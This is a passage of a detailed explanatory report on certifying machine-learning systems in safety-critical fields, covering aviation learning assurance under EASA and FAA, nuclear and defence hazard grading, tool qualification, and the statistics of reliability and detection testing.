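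A missed crack in the reactor's coolant pipework could lead to a serious accident, so the weld reader starts in the upper row. Because an inspector makes the final judgement, the weld reader falls in region 3. If the inspector first reads every radiograph in full without the software's marks, the software can only add findings, and the plant could argue for region 1. If nobody reads the radiographs that the software leaves unmarked, the software has replaced a human decision and moves towards region 4.

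The last case shows a gap in the chart. Radiographs keep for years, so there is plenty of time to verify the weld reader's output, and by that test the reader would stay in region 3 even though nobody verifies it. EASA's rule for tools is better here because it depends on whether people actually verify the output, not whether they could.

The regulators also give some weight to benefits. If a machine takes over work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), they consider that the risk that it damages the box may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the workers.

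### Severity and control in defence

American military programmes use the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a reference page on defence procurement, confirms that the standard covers hazards from AI and autonomous weapons. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible) and by probability, in six levels from frequent to eliminated. Together, the two grades determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low. The higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

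For software, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over the hazard, because past data are a poor guide to how often a particular software function will fail. Severity and control together give a criticality index, which sets the work required. For a catastrophic hazard, one that could kill, the results are:

| Control category | Meaning | Index | Work required |
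|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nobody can intervene in time | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safeguards have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on displayed information | 1 | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A person completes the command or decision, and independent safeguards exist | 2 | The same, without analysis of the code |
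| 4. Influential | The information helps a person decide, but avoiding an accident does not depend on it | 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | None | 5 | None |

A display can therefore rank as high as software that fires a weapon. A presentation to NDIA, an American defence industry association, quotes the reason for putting such a display in category 2: a fault or delay in it "will allow, or fail to prevent, mishap occurrence".

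If the target-recognising drone labels an ambulance as a lorry full of soldiers, people may die, so the hazard is catastrophic. Civilian deaths count because the Pentagon added civilian harm to the standard in September 2023, according to another presentation to NDIA. If the operator cannot fire without confirming each target from a second source, such as video from another aircraft, the software fits category 3 and gets index 2. If the operator sees only the label and a few seconds of video from the same camera, the independent safeguards are missing, and a cautious engineer would choose category 2 and index 1. If the drone fires by itself, the software is in category 1, and the index is still 1.

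So the standard requires the same work whether the operator only approves the label or is absent, which seems right. But index 1 includes code analysis, which reveals very little about a neural network.

An independent check thus lowers the grade of the drone's software, but in aviation it does not change the network's DAL. A military programme that does not do the required work can also record a higher risk and ask a senior official to accept it. Britain's Ministry of Defence also grades AI projects by risk under its directive JSP 936, which covers ethical as well as safety risks and requires more senior approval for riskier projects.

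### When a tool needs qualification

Software that helps to design or maintain a system can do harm only through other people's work, so its grade depends heavily on what those people check. DO-178C already applies a rule to software development tools that is much like EASA's filter for AI tools. A tool needs qualification if the team uses it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. How strict the qualification is depends on the DAL of the software and on what the tool can do wrong. A tool that can put an error into flight software faces stricter demands than one that can only fail to find an error. In their joint paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC likewise tell nuclear companies to consider whether the tool can introduce a fault, whether it can miss one, and whether there is another way to verify its output.

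Suppose a language model writes the conventional code for the runway display. The model needs no qualification if engineers review the code against the requirements and run all the usual tests, as they would for a colleague's work. If a second model replaces the engineers' review, that second model must be qualified. Using the same model for both jobs would be worse still, because if it misread a requirement while writing the code, it may well misread it again while reviewing.

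The program that trains a network is also a tool. EASA asks applicants to state how much they rely on their training environment and to qualify it accordingly. In EASA's landing-system example, the developers would keep that reliance small by doing most of their verification on the finished network as it will run on the aircraft.

Nobody has yet settled how to qualify a tool that contains a learned model. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), slides from a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, points to a draft standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Until such a standard is in force, checking a tool's output will usually be easier than qualifying the tool.

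### When the predicted consequences are wrong

All these grades depend on someone's prediction of what a failure would lead to. The joint nuclear paper gives an example in which the obvious prediction, that a failure would affect only the plant's income, is wrong. An operator uses AI to analyse maintenance data from the turbine, which generates the electricity, and to find jobs that the plant could do less often. With less maintenance, the turbine may shut down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts extra demands on its protection systems. Checking the recommendations one at a time might not reveal this problem, because each could be sensible by itself.

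Aviation's method offers some protection against indirect effects. The FAA requires engineers to consider systems in relation to one another, and even the makers of passenger entertainment must show that their equipment won't start a fire or disturb important systems. Effects that pass through wiring and pipes are fairly easy to trace, but those that pass through people are much harder to predict. The best-known case is the 737 MAX. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of the flight-control function in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds, which two crews failed to do. Congress later told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

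AI adds to this difficulty because a system that is nearly always right can change how people behave. The runway camera is at DAL C only because the pilot looks outside. After a thousand accurate approaches, some pilots will look less, and an error classified as major becomes hazardous. EASA lists complacency as a risk even for the tool that suggests radio frequencies, and it expects applicants to assess whether users will lose their skills.

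A team can test such assumptions before relying on them. It can show pilots a false display in a simulator and measure how many notice and how soon, or add radiographs with known but unmarked cracks to the ones an inspector reviews. If people notice too late, the grade has to go up. EASA also wants applicants to set thresholds and review periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold once the system is in service.

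The applicant carries out the hazard assessment and has a strong financial reason to reach a mild result. EASA will currently consider an application for a learned system in an airliner if the system's failure is classified as major, but not if it is classified as hazardous. A reviewer should therefore question the classification, especially its assumptions about people, before examining the network.

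## Control the data and the training of an aviation system

In clear daylight the runway camera needs DAL C, so EASA will consider it, but the applicant must go through learning assurance. Under EASA's full definition, which Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, the network must meet its requirements and must also generalise, meaning it works on images outside the training data, and be robust, meaning small disturbances in the image do not cause large errors.

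### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the aircraft's requirements to those of each part, build the part at the bottom, and work up the right side, testing each level against its requirements. A team using a neural network has to build both the trained model and the software and hardware that run it in the aircraft, so the drawing has two low points and looks like a W.

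EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean developed this process in a joint project in 2020, and their *CoDANN II* (2021) reproduces the diagram. The first V runs down through data management to training and back up to a verified trained model. The second runs down to implementation and back up through tests of the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The table follows the order of steps in EASA's earlier guidance and gives typical evidence for the runway camera.

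| Step | Evidence the team should have on file |
|---|---|
| Planning | A learning-assurance plan that lists each objective and how the team will meet it |
| Requirements | The network's task, accuracy, ODD and data requirements, with the reviewers' findings |
| Data management | The origin of each image, the labelling rules, and checks of the data against the requirements |
| Preparation for training | The chosen network design, performance measures, training settings and software versions |
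| Training | Logs that show how this version of the model came about |
| Verification of the trained model | Results on test images, including degraded ones, with an analysis of generalisation |
| Implementation | A list of every change made to fit the model onto the flight computer |
| Verification of the inference model | Results of the same tests on the flight computer, compared with the earlier ones |
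| Independent check of data and learning | Findings of reviewers who did not do the work |
| Verification of requirements | A link from each requirement to the test that shows the system meets it |

Teams go through these steps more than once. If the network performs poorly in low sun, for example, they go back to the data, and sometimes to the requirements.

### State the task and its limits

The runway camera's main requirement might be to locate each corner of the runway to within two pixels when the aircraft is between 5 km and 300 m from the threshold. EASA also expects requirements for safety, security and the interfaces with other equipment. The system must monitor whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD), detect images unlike those it was trained on, and record data for later investigation.

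EASA separates the operational domain, which is the set of conditions for the landing system as a whole, from the ODD of the machine-learning constituent. The two can differ, as in this invented example:

| Parameter | Landing system's operational domain | Network's ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 3 km | At least 5 km |
| Approach angle | 2.5° to 3.5° | 2.0° to 4.0° |
| Runway surface | Asphalt or concrete | Asphalt or concrete |
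| Time of day | Sunrise to sunset | Sun at least 5° above the horizon |
| Image blur | Not specified | No more than 1 pixel |

The network's limits on visibility and sun are narrower than the landing system's because the network does not perform well enough outside them. In visibility of 4 km the rest of the landing system still works, but the display must not show a position from the camera. The network's range of approach angles is wider than the system's. EASA allows this in exceptional cases where it improves the model, and here the extra images should help the network near 2.5° and 3.5°. Blur is listed only in the ODD because it affects the camera but not flight planning.

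EASA wants experts in both the aircraft system and the network to review these parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another, but it leaves much of the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) presents a procedure for defining both domains, which researchers at the German Aerospace Center developed because they found that developers had no further guidance. This gap is serious because every later claim about the data depends on the ODD. If the team leaves wet runways out of the ODD, checking the data against it will not reveal that the data contain no wet runways.

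### Set requirements for the data

The team writes its data requirements before it collects images. These requirements cover accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling, protection against corruption, and whether the data are still current. Each should follow from what the network has to do. If the network is allowed an error of two pixels, for example, labels with errors that large are too inaccurate, so the team might require labels accurate to half a pixel. It could check this by having two people label the same 500 images separately and measuring the differences. The team can pay another company to do the labelling, but it must still set the quality required.

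The images can come from test flights, outside suppliers or simulators. Developers can also alter existing images, a technique called data augmentation. EASA mentions rotation, flipping and cropping, but some alterations produce unrealistic images of a runway. A mirrored photograph shows the runway's painted numbers backwards, and a strong rotation may show the runway at an angle that no airliner would reach on a normal approach.

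Data cleaning can also do harm if it removes conditions that pilots will meet, such as when a technician deletes images with glare as "bad data". EASA asks applicants to define and document cleaning operations, and to make sure that the data still meet their requirements after every change.

Some decisions at this stage create derived requirements, which do not follow from higher-level requirements. For example, a team might crop every image to the middle third to save computing time. In a strong crosswind the aircraft's nose points away from the runway, so the runway may fall outside the crop. The safety engineers need to know about the crop, even if the network's developers see it as a minor technical choice. EASA therefore wants evidence that all derived requirements reach the people who do the safety assessment.

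### Find the missing combination

The team must then check that the data are complete (they cover the whole ODD) and representative (they resemble what the camera will record in service). It can start by dividing each parameter into bands and counting the images in each combination of bands. Suppose it has 12,000 images, 50 from each of 240 approaches to 60 runways. "Low sun" means that the sun is 5° to 15° above the horizon.

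| Surface and sun | Visibility 5–10 km | Visibility over 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Asphalt, high sun | 1,900 | 3,100 |
| Asphalt, low sun | 900 | 1,300 |
| Concrete, high sun | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| Concrete, low sun | **0** | 1,400 |

The set has no images that combine a concrete runway, low sun and haze. Counting each condition separately would not reveal this gap, because the set has 4,800 images of concrete runways, 3,600 in low sun and 4,000 in the lower visibility band. The counts for pairs of conditions also look adequate, with 1,400 images of concrete in low sun, 1,200 of concrete in haze and 900 of low sun in haze. The missing combination is difficult because pale concrete has little contrast with its surroundings when haze scatters the evening light.

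The team can fly more approaches in those conditions or generate synthetic images, if it can show that the images are realistic enough. It can also shrink the ODD. EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on another, so the team could require the sun to be at least 15° above the horizon whenever visibility is below 10 km. That is the cheapest solution, but airlines would lose the display on hazy evenings, when pilots might value it most.

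Having some images of a given set of conditions may not be enough. The 900 images of asphalt in low sun and haze come from only 18 approaches. If a test crew flew all 18 at one airport in one week, the images provide little information about other airports.

Counting also becomes impractical as parameters are added. Ten parameters with four bands each give more than a million combinations, too many for any flight-test programme to cover. The team has to argue which parameters affect one another and concentrate on combinations of those. That argument depends on engineering judgement, so a reviewer should examine it as closely as the counts.

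### Split the data, train and verify

EASA expects three independent sets of data. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare designs and settings, and the test set for the final check. Rather than splitting the 12,000 images at random, they should split them by runway, for example 40 runways for training, 8 for validation and 12 for testing, and check the coverage of each set separately. Successive images from one approach look almost alike, so after a random split the test would partly measure how well the network recognises runways from its training data. For less critical systems, EASA may accept some overlap between the test set and the other two.

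The team should choose its performance measures before training and should not look at the test results until it has finished adjusting the network. If the team tests twenty versions and keeps the best, the test set has become another validation set. Records of every training run let a reviewer check that this did not happen. They also let engineers trace a later fault to a particular batch of images or a wrong setting.

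The hardest objective concerns generalisation. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants applicants to give quantifiable bounds on how much worse the network may do on new images than on those already tested. They describe the usual evidence as a mixture of extensive tests and theoretical analysis. When EASA published this objective, it had no complete set of methods for meeting it and expected some to come from the research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP).

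MLEAP worked on methods and tools for three problems: generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of models and algorithms. In its paper for the September conference, EASA calls these topics "central to making AI assurance practicable for aviation". Because MLEAP was research and did not make rules, an applicant who uses one of its methods must still convince EASA that the method suits the particular network and ODD.

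### Move the model to the aircraft and verify it again

Developers usually train on powerful computers with software that is unsuitable for an aircraft. The flight computer is smaller, so engineers may save memory and time by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. The rounding errors from this conversion are tiny individually, but together they can shift the model's estimate of a corner. If the trained model misplaces a corner by 1.8 pixels and the converted model misplaces it by 2.1, the conversion has caused a failure.

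The team therefore documents every change and shows that the network still meets its performance requirements. It runs the same test images on the flight computer and compares the results with the earlier ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers must examine the software and hardware working together to confirm that the results match.

From here on, conventional assurance applies again. But according to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, programmers can trace the code to the definition of the trained model but not to the requirements above it. Learning assurance has to provide the confidence that this missing traceability would otherwise give.

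Finally, the team tests the complete landing system. Even when the runway corners are detected correctly, the conventional software can calculate a wrong position, for example because it uses an old runway survey. Testers must also check that the display goes blank outside the ODD. If the supplier later changes the flight computer, it must analyse which of these test results still hold.

### The European rules now being written

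Most of this process is still guidance. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA's consultation register lists two parts, an explanatory note and a set of detailed specifications called DS.AI. The specifications come with acceptable means of compliance, which are methods EASA accepts in advance for meeting a rule.

The proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2 and deals with assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA told Halldale that organisations must define the operational domain of each AI system, show that their data represent it, keep the data traceable and the data sets independent, and deal with bias. They must also set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations in service. A safety-related system may not keep learning during operation, so developers have to retrain it offline and introduce each new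 version through a controlled change. For now, EASA also limits how critical an AI system's function may be.

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA kept it open for four months, until 10 March 2026. Pilots' associations were among the critics. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. If EASA applied this literally, it would have to reject most image networks, including the runway camera, because no one can yet fully explain how they calculate their results. The ECA also warned against rules that could give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, which is a direct objection to Level 2. *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by the ECA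 and the international pilots' federation, also insists that pilots keep full control and accountability.

In September 2026 EASA had not yet published its responses to the comments, according to AVweb. The second proposal, for the separate areas of aviation, was also still to come. EASA had planned it for 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists seventeen sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design and pilot licensing to air traffic control and ground handling. Without the second proposal, the specifications describe good evidence for an AI system but are not part of the rules under which EASA approves an aircraft.

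EASA's concept paper has no legal force on its own, but in the meantime a special condition can still make its objectives binding on a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), one such EASA condition, requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the paper.

The concept paper's second issue, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 and is the basis for NPA 2025-07. Proposed Issue 3, which EASA released in June 2026, adds Level 3 and two techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from labelled examples. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from rules and facts that people have written down.

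Comments closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* still calls the document a proposal. A company planning a Level 3 system can use the proposal to see what EASA is considering, but should not expect the first set of rules to cover such a system.

### The industry standard

EASA and the FAA both hope to rely on an industry standard for the detail, as they do with DO-178C. The joint committee's ED-324 / ARP6983 follows the same W-shaped process and covers equipment in crewed and uncrewed aircraft and in air traffic control. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue is limited to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and to models that no longer change in service. It goes no higher than DAL C and leaves out information security and human factors.

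The standard would help the runway camera's developers with data and training, but because of these exclusions they would need other evidence that pilots notice a wrong display and that an intruder cannot tamper with the training images.

The standard is still a draft and is due at the end of December 2026. The committee had planned a second SAE ballot for March. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page gives 7 December as the date of the working group's next meeting and lists separate reports on human factors and security for the end of the year. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning should follow by the end of June 2027. The main document has already slipped by six months, so a project manager should not make an approval schedule depend on any of these dates.

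The delay also affects EASA, which needs the standard in time for its own rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic control, covers the whole development of a model, and reflects practical experience from a wide range of companies.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA began with individual projects. Its roadmap says that existing regulations for aircraft systems, which require equipment to perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards, should be adequate for AI that does not change in service. It does not say the same of existing methods, and the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring the safety of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

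Its main distinction is between learned and learning AI. Learned AI is fixed before it enters service, so engineers can assess the version that will fly. Learning AI keeps changing in operation, so no one can assess each version in advance. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations. The runway camera is learned AI. It remains so even if the supplier collects images in service and retrains the network on the ground, as long as each new version goes through assurance before it flies.

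The FAA wants to gain experience with AI where failures do little harm, such as in experimental aircraft, small drones and minor functions, before it moves to more critical uses. It also objects to describing AI as if it were a person, because this blurs who is responsible. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. EASA has a category for "human-AI teaming", so an applicant to both regulators may have to describe the same system to each in different terms.

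Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, reports that the two authorities agreed in June to harmonise the approval of new technologies and speed up the integration of automated flight-deck systems. The agreement does not settle what evidence is required to approve a neural network. Until the authorities agree on that, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design their machine-learning components to meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point.

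### Why a good process does not prove good behaviour

The FAA's more basic concern is that the industry standard concentrates on how developers build a network and gives too little weight to what the finished network does. A team could follow every step, keep perfect records and still produce a network that misplaces the runway in conditions nobody thought of. Evidence about the development process is more convincing for conventional software because reviewers can also read the code.

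Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics of a trained model that the FAA has described in meetings with industry: precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, the confidence warranted in each output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for these characteristics and then show that the deployed system meets them.

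Academic critics have also questioned EASA's objectives. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) accepts the general process but repeats the criticism that applicants can verify some objectives only by experiment and others not at all. If that is right, an applicant may produce a document for every objective without establishing that all of them have been met.

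At an FAA meeting in August 2025, the group that wrote the standard replied to the concern about safety that developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment, and cannot use the standard if that assessment calls for more than DAL C. The ban on learning in service also removes a source of unexpected behaviour. The group also cited the standard's performance thresholds, which come from the needs of the whole system. It argued that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

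The first part of this reply is sound but does not answer the FAA. A limit of DAL C reduces the harm a bad network can do, but it does not show that a particular network is good. The performance thresholds are a better answer, because tests against them measure behaviour. The claim that a model is either correct or incorrect is the weakest part, because a network's requirements allow some errors.

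The FAA is right that approval should depend on how the finished system behaves. But it also needs evidence about the development process, because a measured error rate means little unless the reviewer knows where the test images came from. If the developers trained on some of those images, or dropped the difficult ones, the measured error rate will be lower than the network's true rate. Only records of the process can rule this out. Applicants should therefore present test results and process evidence together, with each result linked to the history of the data behind it.

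### What authorities have approved so far

Few public cases exist, and some of the best known are not product approvals. The clearest is Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser, the compact network that replaces a conventional algorithm. Collins chose a simple function at DAL D, with a pilot who decides whether to follow the advice. It gave the FAA a paper on the network's design, ODD, training data, training process and test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, the document it uses to settle new questions on a project. The agreement covers how Collins can show that the network meets the rules, but does not by itself approve the product for use in an aircraft.

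The FAA also cites ACAS X, the latest family of collision-avoidance standards, as an existing use of machine learning. Engineers used machine learning to develop the risk models behind its warnings. This is a precedent for learning at the design stage, but not for a network that interprets images, like the runway camera's.

In Europe, several manufacturers and suppliers had applied to EASA by 2025, and Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 mentions none. It describes AI as "already being explored" in aircraft and air traffic management, and lists guidance, research and proposed rules as recent achievements, but no approved product.

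| System | Function | Level | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins cruise-altitude adviser | Suggests altitudes to pilots | DAL D | FAA agreement on means of compliance |
| ACAS X | Warns of collisions and advises pilots | Differs between versions | Published standards; learning used in design |
| Daedalean landing system | Guides pilots to the runway by camera | AI Level 1 | Worked example in EASA guidance |
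| Boeing auto-taxi project | Moves an aircraft on the ground | AI Level 2 | Worked example in EASA guidance |
| Climb and descent prediction | Helps air traffic controllers to predict flight paths | AI Level 1 | Worked example in EASA guidance |

EASA uses the worked examples to try out its guidance and says that it has applied the guidance to them only in part. They are not approvals, though they are easy to mistake for them. EASA's publicity can be misread in the same way. At its conference in September 2026, EASA held an "AI Olympics" with ten finalists chosen from fifty entries, including a cockpit system that helps crews compare options. Attendees voted for the winners, so a medal is not evidence that a system meets aviation rules.

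Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the Spanish flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035 and none at Level 3B until 2050. Those dates are Mitchell's account, not a published EASA schedule, and EASA's current guidance already allows applications at Level 2. The lack of a close precedent is a more immediate problem for the runway camera. Its developers should agree with the authority on the ODD, the data requirements and the test measures before they pay for the first flight to collect images.

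## Measure whether the trained model is reliable enough

Once the runway camera's developers have trained and frozen their network, they have to show how rarely it fails. They can run it for a long time and count the failures, which works for modest reliability targets. Testing for the strictest targets this way would take longer than any project can last, and the count is harder to interpret when the software is learned.

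### How long a clean run must be

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and one failure makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). After a clean run, testers can rule out any rate that would have made such a run improbable. For a confidence level C, they set e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solve for the rate:

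λ = −ln(1 − C) / n

The testers can then claim, with confidence C, that the true failure rate is below this value. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
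| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the 10⁻⁵ target takes some 474,000 hours.

In clear daylight, a misleading runway display is a major failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Cruising does not test the camera, because it works only in the last minute or two of a flight. If flights last two hours on average and end in one approach, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, and the team needs about 150,000 approaches without a failure to show that the system meets it. A test aircraft flying twenty approaches a day would take about twenty years. Three hundred airliners landing four times a day could record as many in about four months. They would have to carry the camera with its display switched off, and someone would have to compare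 its positions with a reliable record of the flight path.

Testing cannot practically show that a system's failure probability is as low as 10⁻⁹. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. The paper also tries reliability growth models, which extrapolate from faults already found and repaired. For one experimental program, the model predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that the last fault alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

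Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely and can be tested quickly. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough to check the same target. The weld reader is such a system, since a computer can read thousands of stored radiographs overnight, but the supply of real cracks will limit its testing long before computing time does.

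*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer updates an initial belief about the failure rate with the test results. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees 1,000 hours without failure should give only even odds that the system will run for another 1,000. An observer who finishes that test believing that the typical time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it at the start. Littlewood and Strigini did not think the aviation target was excessive, because at 10⁻⁹ per hour a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

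### Why the count can mislead for a learned model

The formula assumes that the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that the test cases must be statistically representative, because the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Test crews tend to fly in reasonable weather from a few convenient airports. A network that has made 150,000 approaches to dry European runways without a failure may do worse in a country that paints its runway markings differently, and how much worse cannot be estimated from the test hours.

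It also assumes that failures are independent. An image network's failures come in clusters, because whatever causes an error in one image is usually still there in the next. If low sun on pale concrete hides a runway's edge, the network will probably get most images from that approach wrong, and those from the next evening's approach as well.

The error rate a team can claim depends heavily on what it counts as a trial. The earlier example set aside 12 runways for testing, with four approaches to each and 50 images from each approach, or 2,400 images in all. If the network makes no serious error on any of them and every image counts as a separate trial, the team can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.13%. If the network would either succeed or fail on all the images from an approach, there are only 48 trials, and the bound is 6%. If the same is true of all the images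 of a runway, there are 12 trials and the bound is 22%. A reviewer should therefore ask what the applicant counted as a trial before looking at the percentage.

Test hours also apply only to the version of the network that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so confidence in the repaired version has to come from running it again. The same applies to retraining, which may change every weight in the network. The team can rerun the stored images on the new version in a day, but it cannot treat the old version's clean flight record as a record of the new one.

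### Count detections for the weld reader

The weld reader either marks a crack or misses it, so the natural measure is the proportion of cracks it finds, not its failures per hour. Inspectors often ask for at least 90% detection with 95% confidence. The smallest test that can show this uses 29 cracks, and the reader must find them all. If it found only 90% of cracks in general, its chance of finding all 29 would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, which is below the 5% limit. With 28 cracks the chance would be 5.2%, which is too high.

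If the reader misses one crack, the developers cannot simply add another to the test. A test that allows one miss needs 46 cracks. Even a reader that truly finds 95% of cracks has only a 23% chance of finding all 29, so a supplier who expects to pass needs either a much better reader or a larger test that allows some misses. For 99% detection, the minimum rises to 299 cracks without a miss.

These must be 29 different cracks, since 29 radiographs of the same crack count as a single trial. They must also be of the kind named in the claim. If most are 5 mm deep, the result is not evidence about 1 mm cracks. Real cracks are scarce, so developers often have to make them in test pieces, and artificial cracks can be easier to see than real ones. The plant also needs a separate test for each type of weld it will rely on the reader to inspect. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn, using a very similar example,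 that whether a weld-inspection model trained on one type of metal weld will work on another depends heavily on its training data.

A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. The reader gives each suspicious place a score, and the developers choose the threshold above which it marks the place. A lower threshold catches more cracks and also marks more harmless scratches and shadows. Suppose a plant has 10,000 radiographs, of which 50 show a crack:

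| Threshold | Cracks found | Sound welds marked | Cracks missed in the plant | False alarms in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 1% | 9 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 6% | 3 or 4 | 600 |
| 0.2 | 98% | 25% | 1 | 2,500 |

The lowest threshold may not be the safest, because only about one mark in fifty would be a real crack, and inspectors who dismiss forty-nine false alarms may well dismiss the real crack too. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms they can examine properly. The developers must fix it before the final test, because if they try several thresholds and report the one that finds all 29 cracks, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

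By the same arithmetic, the drone's testers need about 3,000 ambulances in separate scenes without an error to show that it mislabels fewer than one in a thousand. A high average score over all vehicles is no substitute, because ambulances may be a tiny part of the test set.

### What recent landing experiments measured

Published experiments on camera-based landing mostly measure performance per image rather than per approach, and most of the images are synthetic. *LARD 2.0* includes about 110,000 synthetic images from five image generators. It tests detectors that draw a box around each runway, with half of the airports reserved for testing. It scores them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed runways and false detections. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough.

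One detector scored 0.967 on runways within the operational design domain (ODD) and 0.908 when the researchers also counted runways just outside it. It found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways just outside the ODD. A second detector, whose training included such runways, found 7,808. A third, trained on images from a single flight simulator, did well on that simulator and poorly on the other sources. All the images show good weather, so the scores don't measure performance in bad weather, when a pilot would most want help.

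A detector can also score well and still have a fault that matters to the next stage. The second network looks for runway corners inside the box, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, tested two detectors that scored 97% and 98% by the usual measure. When they accepted only boxes that enclosed the entire runway, the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%.

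Their remedy was conformal prediction. They measured the detector's errors on a set of calibration images, calculated how much larger the boxes had to be to cover the runway at least 70% of the time, and enlarged every later box by that margin. The enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74% to 77% of cases, and the stricter scores rose to between 53% and 57%. The method requires no knowledge of how the network works, but the guarantee holds only if conditions in use match those in the calibration set. Like failure-free testing, it is also limited by a shortage of data. By the formula Zouzou and colleagues used, a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ would require about 400,000 calibration images.

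*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels in locating the runway corners with three different networks. An average is the wrong measure for a limit of two pixels, because individual errors can exceed the limit even when the average is well below it. If errors follow the bell curve that the researchers assume, an average error of 0.8 pixels corresponds to a standard deviation of about one pixel, and nearly 5% of coordinates would be wrong by more than two pixels. Each image has eight coordinates, two for each corner, so if the errors were independent, about 31% of images would contain at least one error over the limit. The researchers also divided their images at random, so some of the test runways may have appeared in the training data. In one example,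 the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close.

Only one of these experiments gives the kind of failure probability a safety engineer needs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) tested a prototype runway detector in a flight simulator, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway. A program used each result to choose the next trial, concentrating on conditions that were both likely in service and likely to cause a miss. The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images. Weighting each condition by how often an aircraft would meet it gave an estimated failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one miss in 170. Sampling ordinary approaches at random would have produced only about six misses in as many trials, too few for a precise estimate.

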